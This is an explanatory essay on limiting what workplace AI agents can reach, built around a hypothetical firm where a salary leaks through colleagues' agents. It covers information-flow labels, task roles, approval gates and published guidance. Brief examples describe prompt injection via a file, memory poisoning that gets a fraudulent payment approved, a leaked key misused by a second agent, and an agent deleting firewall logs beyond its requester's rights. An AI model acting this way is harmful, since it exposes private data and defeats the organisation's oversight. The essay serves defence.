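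Checking the search filter would not have revealed this fault. The rule has to hold on every route, because a single route that ignores it is enough to expose an entry. For instance, if a meeting summary cites Ana's note by its identifier, Ben's agent doesn't need search to find the note. The retest after the repair found no fault, but it covered only fetching by identifier, so it doesn't show whether search had improved.

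Even correct checks on both routes wouldn't have protected Lena if Ana's agent had saved the note with a scope that included Ben. The scope determines who may read an entry, but not what a reader's agent may do with it.

MemClaw kept good records of where entries came from. In 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before, the researchers could trace every chain back to its start and identify each writer. This worked because their test software recorded the source of each new entry. An agent that saves a summary without recording its sources would break the chain.

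### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control uses such records to decide where data may go. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply it to agents.

CaMeL splits the work between two models. The planning model receives Ben's request but not the files, and writes the steps as a short program. The second model reads the files and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks the policy before every tool call. A planted instruction in Northgate's file can't add a step, because the model that chooses the steps never reads the file.

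FIDES lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. Trusted code around each tool labels the results for confidentiality and integrity, and the labels follow the data through the run. FIDES can also give the model a placeholder instead of a result. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the result, so the hidden contents don't influence its next decision.

To see how labels would work at Brackwell, suppose HR approves sharing Ana's note, which includes Lena's salary, with the planning group. The group includes Ben but nobody outside the company. Let *r*(*x*) be the set of people who may receive *x*.

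1. Ben asks his agent to tell the recruiter roughly what salespeople earn. His own words carry no restriction, so *r*(request) is everyone.
2. The agent opens Ana's note. The system allows this because Ben belongs to the planning group, and *r*(note) is that group.
3. The agent writes a draft that uses both, so the draft may go only to people who may receive both: *r*(draft) = *r*(request) ∩ *r*(note), which is the planning group.
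4. The agent calls the external mail tool with the recruiter as the recipient. The recruiter isn't in *r*(draft), so the system refuses the call.

Ben may still email recruiters, and the mail tool is still on his agent's list, but the system blocks this call because of where the draft's contents came from. It would also block the call if the agent had changed "$84,000" to "the mid-eighties", which a filter searching for the exact figure would miss. Ben's agent could still write to the recruiter using a published salary survey.

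If HR hadn't approved the note, it would have kept the salary files' label, and Ana's agent couldn't have saved it in the planning folder because some of the folder's readers aren't in HR. Bell–LaPadula has the same effect, but it fixes a level for the program in advance, whereas here the restriction depends on the sources of each piece of data.

The example assumes that the planning folder keeps the label. If the folder stores only the text, Ben's agent receives an ordinary note, with no label to make the mail tool refuse. Several later systems deal with labels that must cross such boundaries. According to Zhou and Zhang, GAAP keeps a history of disclosures from one task to the next, and SafeFlow carries risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages and agents. Multi-CaMeL separates trusted instructions from data when one agent writes to another, so that the receiving agent doesn't treat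 web text from a colleague's agent as an instruction.

Another successor, LLMbda, is a formal model of agent conversations, backed by computer-checked proofs instead of tests. Its theorems about *noninterference* limit how far a change in protected data can affect what an outsider sees. In the simplest case, the recruiter would receive an identical email whether Lena earned $84,000 or $90,000. The proofs cover the model, so a real product gets the same guarantee only if it follows the model's rules everywhere.

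Labels can block useful work, and how much they block depends partly on how finely a system tracks data. Suppose Ben's agent reads Ana's note and then, in the same run, tries to tell Northgate that its pumps will ship on Tuesday. A system with one label for the whole run would block the message, although it contains nothing from the note. CaMeL tracks individual values, so it could allow the message. Zhou and Zhang compare these systems by what they control and assume, but don't rank them by how many tasks they complete.

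### Stopping a leak through a colleague's agent

All four approaches can prevent some misuse by a user's own agent. They differ much more in how they handle Ana's note, where each agent stays within its permissions.

| Control | Misuse by the user's own agent | A leak through a colleague's agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools unlocked by role | Blocks tools outside the role and amounts over its limits | Not stopped if both roles include the shared folder | All calls going through the server |
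| Permissions fitted to the task | Blocks tools the task doesn't need | Stopped only if a rule forbids reading the folder and sending mail in the same run | A correct reading of the task |
| Checks at the resource | Blocks files and records outside the grant | Stopped only if HR agents can't write to shared stores | Correct descriptions, and checks on every route |
| Information-flow control | Blocks sending data to people its label excludes | Stopped if the label survives every copy | Correct labels |

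Resource checks could stop the note by closing the planning folder to HR agents, but that would also block harmless notes, as the gateway rule does. A label stops only data that isn't allowed to go further, so Ana's agent could still save the date of the next hiring meeting.

But labels are a poor defence against other mistakes. If Ben's agent misunderstands him and refunds the wrong order, labels don't help because no secret has leaked. A refund limit or a permission for one particular order would help, so it makes sense to use several of these controls together. Parisel makes a similar point about Progent and MiniScope, which mainly control individual agents, and suggests using the map of agents' combined permissions to decide where to add checks or approval gates.

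The evidence that these controls stop leaks between colleagues is weaker than the table may suggest. AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks used to evaluate Progent and other systems, measures whether an agent finishes its work and whether a planted attack succeeds. Ana's note involves no attacker, so a system could do very well on both measures and still reveal Lena's salary. Zhou and Zhang propose tests that also check permissions an agent holds but doesn't use during a successful run, because it could use them in the next run.

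### Wrong labels and refused work

A label protects data only if it is right, and people disagree about what is sensitive. Noyan had the language model label each of the 600 requests as low, medium or high sensitivity, then compared its labels with a human reviewer's on the sample of 60. The two agreed on only 60% of the sample. When the model chose "medium", the reviewer's choices were split almost evenly among the three levels. Noyan left these labels out of the measurements. A company that asked a model to label every document this way would get many labels that its own staff would reject.

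One answer is to label data by its source. In FIDES, code around the tool does this, so nobody has to judge each sentence. Everything from the salary files would get HR's label, which would have covered Lena's salary. It wouldn't cover a salary that a manager mentions in an email to Ben, because Ben's mailbox isn't an HR store. SafeFlow uses a model to mark such risks in messages, which covers more cases but again allows errors of judgement.

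Brackwell could also choose the stricter label when in doubt. This protects more data, but it also makes the system refuse more legitimate work, which is the other main objection to these systems. Labels tend to become more restrictive as an agent reads more documents. If one document is for Ana and Ben and another is for Ben and Chen, a summary of both may go only to Ben. After ten documents, there may be nobody left who can receive the result.

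But a refusal doesn't have to end the task. Zhou and Zhang describe Prudentia, which uses the labels when planning so that the agent avoids restricted data it doesn't need. A system called APPA moves risky work into an isolated branch and lets the agent recover under set rules. For the recruiter, Prudentia's approach would mean starting with a published salary survey and not opening Ana's note.

When a task needs restricted data, someone with authority can relax the data's label, which security researchers call *declassification*. For example, HR might approve a pay range for recruiters while keeping individual salaries private. This works only if HR checks what it is releasing. A person who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them, so the system should request approval only when a message would cross an important boundary.

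Noyan's design, like AWS's gateway, can run at first without enforcing its rules, so Brackwell could correct any that would cause needless refusals before they interrupt anyone's work. During the trial, though, the system would record Ben's email to the recruiter without blocking it.

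## How should an organisation decide who gets what?

Software can check every call an agent makes, but somebody at Brackwell still has to write the policy it checks them against. That person must decide whether Ana's agent may save files in the planning folder and whether Ben's may email a recruiter, then answer similar questions for about a thousand colleagues. Deciding each employee's case separately would take months, so Brackwell needs a general rule. The five main candidates lead to different decisions about Ana and Ben.

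### Rules that start from the person

The simplest rule lets an agent do whatever its user is allowed to do. Brackwell has already decided which files Ben can open, and Ben is responsible for his own work. A narrower limit can also seem pointless, since Ben could do by hand anything the limit stops his agent from doing.

Checking the user's rights also stops an agent with broad permissions of its own from doing things the user isn't allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on a company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If the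 deletion had also required the requester to have permission, the agent would have had to refuse.

But employees can open far more than they use, and an agent can search all of it. Supporters of the rule reply that the company should correct those permissions instead of restricting its agents. Brackwell should correct them, but even with every permission corrected, Ben would still have both the planning folder and his email account, because he needs them for his job. His rights are therefore a good upper limit on his agent's access but a poor default.

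Another option is to assign tools by department or seniority. The company directory already lists both, so an administrator can set this up quickly and a new employee gets the right tools on the first day. Seniority also makes some sense as a criterion, since a manager whom Brackwell trusts to sign a contract can presumably have an agent that sends one.

Senior people also see the most sensitive data, so this rule gives the most powerful tools to the agents that could leak the most. South's finance chief, whose agent reveals salaries in a group channel, would get some of the most powerful tools. A person's department is also a poor guide to their tasks. Ana's agent shouldn't browse the web while it reads health forms, but a colleague in HR writing a job advert may need their agent to look up what competitors offer.

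I think granting tools by department works for harmless ones, such as a search of the staff handbook, because a rough rule in force is better than a precise one that nobody finishes writing. For any other tool, an employee's department is more useful for deciding whether they may request it than for deciding whether they get it.

### Rules that start from the task or the data

In July 2026 Microsoft advised companies to build agents' roles around "discrete tasks, not teams or org charts". Its examples are small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket". When a job involves both gathering evidence and fixing a problem, it recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, with extra approval before an agent deletes or exports anything or changes someone's privileges.

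Microsoft describes how broader roles end up giving agents too much access. A team gives an agent a general "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants write access, usually more than the fix requires, and seldom reviews the role afterwards. With task roles, the fix would have needed its own role, and someone would have had to decide what that role included.

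The drawback is that this takes many roles, since Ben has one job title but might do thirty different tasks in a month. Okta, which sells identity software, goes further in *How to implement least privilege for AI agents*, arguing that an agent's needs don't map to roles at all, only to particular actions on particular resources. Microsoft's answer is to keep one lasting identity for each agent, with a minimal role, and to add rights for a single job that lapse when the job ends. A role also doesn't have to name every record. For example, "Update a customer about an order" can be one role if the customer database checks which customer the run concerns.

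Microsoft itself points out that several reasonable task roles can add up to a dangerous one. Each of an agent's connections to email, files, support tickets and a code repository may look low-risk, but the agent may be able to combine what it finds in ways nobody approved. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse permissions in aggregate. Its example involves a single agent, whereas Lena's salary passed through several.

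The fourth rule restricts tools less and instead limits where each kind of data may go. This is closest to what Brackwell cares about. Nobody there minds Ben's agent sending email unless the email contains Lena's salary. The usual complaint is that data labels are often wrong and accumulate until hardly anyone can receive the result.

Companies can avoid some of this trouble by keeping the data away from the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes agents that work with placeholders. Ana's agent would write a pay letter with a marker where the salary belongs. Trusted software would then check that the letter is allowed to contain the salary and fill in the number. The agent would never see the figure, so it couldn't copy it into a note.

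Placeholders wouldn't have helped with Ana's original question, whether the budget would cover three more salespeople, because the answer depends on the numbers. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest an approach like CaMeL's, where the agent writes a program to process the data instead of reading it. Ana would get a total, and Lena's salary would never enter the agent's notes.

### The same tools for everyone

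The last rule gives every employee's agent the same tools and makes approval depend on the action. Ben's agent could draft a quote freely, but it would need his approval to send it and a second person's approval to issue a refund. Brackwell would maintain one list of actions instead of a list for each role, and no employee would have to request a tool. File permissions would still apply, so Dee's agent could have the HR search tool but find no files with it.

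This works for obviously risky actions. It fails for Ana's note, because saving a document in an internal folder looks routine, but that step took Lena's salary out of HR. Brackwell would still need the fourth rule to put the gate in the right place, even if it rated risk more carefully by the criteria Okta suggests: financial impact, data sensitivity, irreversibility and regulatory exposure. This is because the sensitivity of a saved file depends on what is in it and who can open the folder.

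The rules work better in combination. Under the overlap rule, an agent gets only the tools that both its user's rights and its task role allow. Who may see the data then determines which of those tools the agent may hold together, and actions that are still risky need approval. Employees shouldn't get a tool for their agents because of seniority alone.

### What the official and industry guidance recommends

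The main guidance doesn't settle on a single rule, and NIST has so far published mostly questions. Booth and colleagues asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, which is Brackwell's problem with Ben. Galluzzo (2026), one of Booth's co-authors, said in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper drew over 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a project to demonstrate solutions.

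OWASP (2025), a community project on software security, published a list of the ten most critical risks in agentic applications. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches most of the entries to real incidents. The entry most relevant to tool assignment is "Identity & Privilege Abuse". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates it with a programming assistant that holds a powerful key to a company's code. The key leaks to a less privileged agent when one hands work to the other, and an attacker then gets the second agent to make private code public.

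OWASP also promotes *least agency*, which Aikido, a security company, summarises as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege. If two agents both have permission to send Ben's mail, but one sends it immediately and the other waits for his approval, they have the same privilege but the second has less agency.

The most detailed advice on roles comes from the *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. It includes sample roles for a bank. A customer service agent may read account information but not change it or transfer money, and a risk assessment agent may analyse customers' finances but not carry out decisions. FINOS tells companies to keep a table of what each type of agent can access, with a business reason for each grant. The table lists types of agents, so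 it doesn't settle what happens when Ana and Dee use the same type. Okta addresses this by checking both the agent's permissions and the user's.

These documents agree that an agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, that its access should expire, and that a person should approve the most consequential actions. JPMorganChase listed similar practices in comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, but it was still building the framework it described.

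The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents draw on one another. The allied agencies refer readers to OWASP, Reid and colleagues recommend both, and Okta cites FINOS, which cites OWASP and NIST. Neither the agencies nor FINOS measured how many leaks their rules prevent. The advice mostly applies old security principles to agents, which is a decent reason to follow it even though it hasn't been tested much.

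The guidance differs most on **sensitive data**. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would bar Ana's agent from every salary file. FINOS assumes that agents will read customers' financial records and tries to limit what the agents do with those records. The agencies' advice is safer, but Brackwell would lose much of the benefit of giving HR an agent by following it. A reasonable compromise is to start with HR policies and job adverts and expand access in phases, as the agencies also recommend.

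Sources also disagree somewhat about whether **agents should approve other agents' work**. The allied agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. FINOS recommends something similar. But Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model share blind spots. They cite Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second agent that saw only the text of Ben's email wouldn't have helped anyway.

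On **identity**, Reid and colleagues say agents shouldn't operate under the credentials of the person they work for. That excludes impersonation and Chen's habit of publishing agents on his own account. Delegated identity can still satisfy the advice because the agent keeps a separate identity.

Few of the documents consider how **colleagues' agents** might interact when nobody connected them on purpose, but Reid and colleagues do. Their conversations with industry representatives in 2026 suggested that companies rarely link agents deliberately, but that different employees' agents may interact through shared documents, calendars or code. To keep one person's data out of another's work, Reid and colleagues suggest giving an agent only the information it is allowed to pass on. Applied strictly, this means Ana's agent shouldn't have salary data in its context while it writes to a folder Ben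 can read.

### What restriction costs

Every restriction takes work to maintain. Suppose Brackwell defined a role for each combination of 12 departments, four grades and five sites. It would have 240 roles for 1,000 people, or about four people per role, and would have to revise them after every reorganisation. Task roles can be just as hard to maintain if the company creates one for each customer or project.

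A modest set of task roles is manageable. With 30 roles and 40 tools, FINOS's table would have 1,200 cells, but if the average role includes six tools and a blank cell means "no", a reviewer has only 180 grants to examine. At two minutes each, that takes six hours, and a company of Brackwell's size can do it every quarter. This estimate excludes the harder job of making each product enforce the table. FINOS warns that consistent enforcement across several systems takes significant effort.

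FINOS also warns that restricting agents too much may make them less effective, but it offers no measurements. The results from Skilder and from Malik and colleagues' data-centre system suggest that, with a capable model, well-designed limits reduce effectiveness only slightly. However, these results come from people testing their own systems, and a company that writes its rules carelessly should expect a larger reduction.

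Approval gates have a different drawback: people stop reading what they approve. According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers come to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests also wear them down until they approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work at all. Reid and colleagues give no rate for any of this, so Brackwell can't use their work to estimate how many bad emails Ben would approve.

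The review load depends heavily on who approves the agents' requests. Suppose 60 salespeople have agents that each send 15 emails a day, and checking an email takes 20 seconds. If the salespeople check their own agents' emails, each spends five minutes a day. A single security officer would need five hours a day to check all 900, and would probably soon start skimming. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when requests exceed it.

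They also recommend planting requests that a reviewer ought to refuse. If Brackwell's reviewers catch 12 of 20, they are missing about 40% of mistakes of that kind, and Brackwell shouldn't rely on the gate alone to protect salaries. I would run this test first, because it measures how well the company's own staff catch bad requests, which Brackwell would otherwise have to guess.

Reviewers need to see more than the agent's account of why an action is safe. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an assistant tells a finance employee that it has checked a supplier payment against policy. The check relied on a false entry that someone had planted in the assistant's memory, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. An approval screen should also show the recipient and the source files.

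The third worry is that employees who can't get a tool at work will use one that the company doesn't control. There is little evidence for this, though it sounds likely. Okta warns about agents that the IT department can't see, but it links them to broad credentials that nobody cuts back and to a lack of central governance, not to strict limits. Its one survey figure is that 74% of IT application leaders see agents as a new way for attackers to get in, which measures concern rather than how many staff use unapproved tools.

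The real incidents don't settle the question either. The Ontario physician and the Vercel employee both used AI products that their organisations hadn't arranged, but no account suggests that either had been refused anything first. Surveys find that many employees build agents but don't explain why.

Brackwell can still lower the risk with little effort by answering requests for tools within a day or two and recording the ones it refuses. If many salespeople ask for the same tool, the ceiling is probably wrong.

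### Data first, then people

Brackwell should begin with its data, because it can't tell which tools are dangerous for Ana until it knows who may see the data she works with.

| Data | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Health files | Named HR caseworkers, including Ana |
| Salary files | HR pay staff, including Ana |
| Hiring plan | The planning group, including Ana and Ben |
| Customer records | Sales staff, and each customer for its own orders |
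| Engineering files | Engineers, and Dee for one project |
| Published pump specifications | Anyone |

The next step is to find the outbound channels. Whether a tool is one depends on the data. Let Aud(*d*) be the people who may receive data *d*, and Rec(*t*) everyone whom tool *t* can reach. The tool is an outbound channel for that data if

Rec(*t*) ⊄ Aud(*d*)

or, in words, if the tool can reach even one person who isn't cleared. External mail is an outbound channel for nearly everything in the table. Saving a file in the planning folder is harmless for the hiring plan, which everyone in the group may read, but it's an outbound channel for salaries, because Ben is in the group.

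The same test applies to the agent Chen built to summarise planning meetings. It emails everyone on the invitation, so it's safe only if all of them belong to the planning group. Telling the agent to leave out private details isn't enough. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit privacy instructions.

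### The choice that changes

Brackwell can now set ceilings. On its own, Ana's agent seems safe with tools to search salary files, read the planning folder and save documents there. It has no web access or external mail, and only colleagues can open the folder. An administrator who reviewed Ana's permissions without looking at Ben's would probably approve all three tools.

Brackwell can test combinations by listing, for each shared store, whose agents write to it, whose agents read it, and what the readers' agents can send. It then doesn't have to compare all 499,500 pairs of employees. In the planning folder's case, Ana's agent writes to the folder and Ben's agent reads it and can send external mail, so salaries can travel from HR to a recruiter.

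Changing Ana's permissions makes more sense than taking external mail away from Ben's agent, because Ben uses that tool every day and removing it would block only one way for data to get out. Permission to save in the planning folder changes from "yes" to "no" for any agent that can open salary files.

Ana still has to work on the hiring plan, so she gets two agents. Her *pay agent* can search salary files and save documents in HR's folders. Her *planning agent* can use the planning folder but can't open HR's files. When the plan needs a pay total, Ana types it in herself, after checking that it covers enough people to hide any one salary. Ben also gets a planning agent, and a *customer agent* that can use external mail but can't access the planning folder.

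This is easy to get wrong because of how Claude combines roles. Giving Ana both a pay role and a planning role would put the two sets of tools back together, so Brackwell has to attach each ceiling to a separate agent. The two agents also need separate memories, or the pay agent could save Lena's salary in a note that the planning agent later reads.

The table gives the ceilings for all four people. Each agent acts with its user's delegated permissions, so a "yes" never lets an agent open a file that its user can't.

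| Tool | Ana, HR | Ben, sales | Chen, engineering | Dee, contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search health files | No | No | No | No |
| Search salary files | Pay agent only | No | No | No |
| Save in HR folders | Pay agent only | No | No | No |
| Read and save in planning folder | Planning agent only | Planning agent only | No | No |
| Search customer records | No | Customer agent only | No | No |
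| Search engineering files | No | No | Yes | One project |
| Ask about published pump specifications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open web pages | No | Customer agent, approved sites | Approved sites | No |
| Send external mail | No | Customer agent, after Ben approves | No | No |
| Issue refunds | No | No | No | No |
| Publish an agent for others | No | No | After a second person approves | No |

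Ana's agent can't help her with health files, although she is allowed to read them herself. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a colleague's diagnosis, so the allied agencies' advice against sensitive tasks seems most persuasive here. The pay agent can still use salary files because pay letters are repetitive work and it has no way to send the files outside HR. A more cautious company could withhold salary files too for the first few months.

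Chen gets broad access to engineering files but can't publish an agent alone, because one carelessly built agent can change what hundreds of colleagues can reach. His pump agent has to stop using his account. Colleagues who ask it about published specifications can share a service account that opens only those documents, and anyone who needs more has to sign in with their own account. Dee can then ask about her own project but can no longer reach other projects through Chen's account.

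### Gates and end dates

An organisation should require approval for the few actions that remain risky within these ceilings. Ben approves mail to customers because he knows what he meant to say and who should receive it. A second person should approve publishing an agent or giving more people access to a folder, because the person making the change may not see whom it exposes. Drafts and files that stay within their permitted audience need no approval. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

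The directorate also lists outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need a person's approval. If Brackwell required approval for every web page, Ben might face hundreds of requests a day and would soon approve them without reading them. Brackwell can instead approve a list of sites in advance, such as customers' own, and ask him only about others. An agent can still send data to an approved site, so the list should exclude any site where an agent could post publicly.

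Every grant also needs an end date. Dee's should end automatically on the last day of her contract. If Ben's customer agent needs an old contract for one quote, that access should end when the quote is finished. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice, and that teams often grant administrator rights to get a pilot working and never reduce them.

Each agent should also have a named owner. The allied agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any that aren't listed. If Chen leaves, his agents should stop until someone else takes responsibility for them. Microsoft advises practising this kind of shutdown, including withdrawing credentials.

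A quarterly review would catch most outdated permissions, but some changes need a review sooner. Microsoft recommends fresh approval whenever an agent's work changes materially. At Brackwell, a change in who can read a folder matters just as much. Suppose someone wants to add Dee to the planning folder so that she can comment on one page. The agents' tools would stay the same, but Dee isn't cleared for the hiring plan, and she could read everything Ana's and Ben's planning agents save there. Brackwell should repeat the test for that folder before adding her, or just send her the page.
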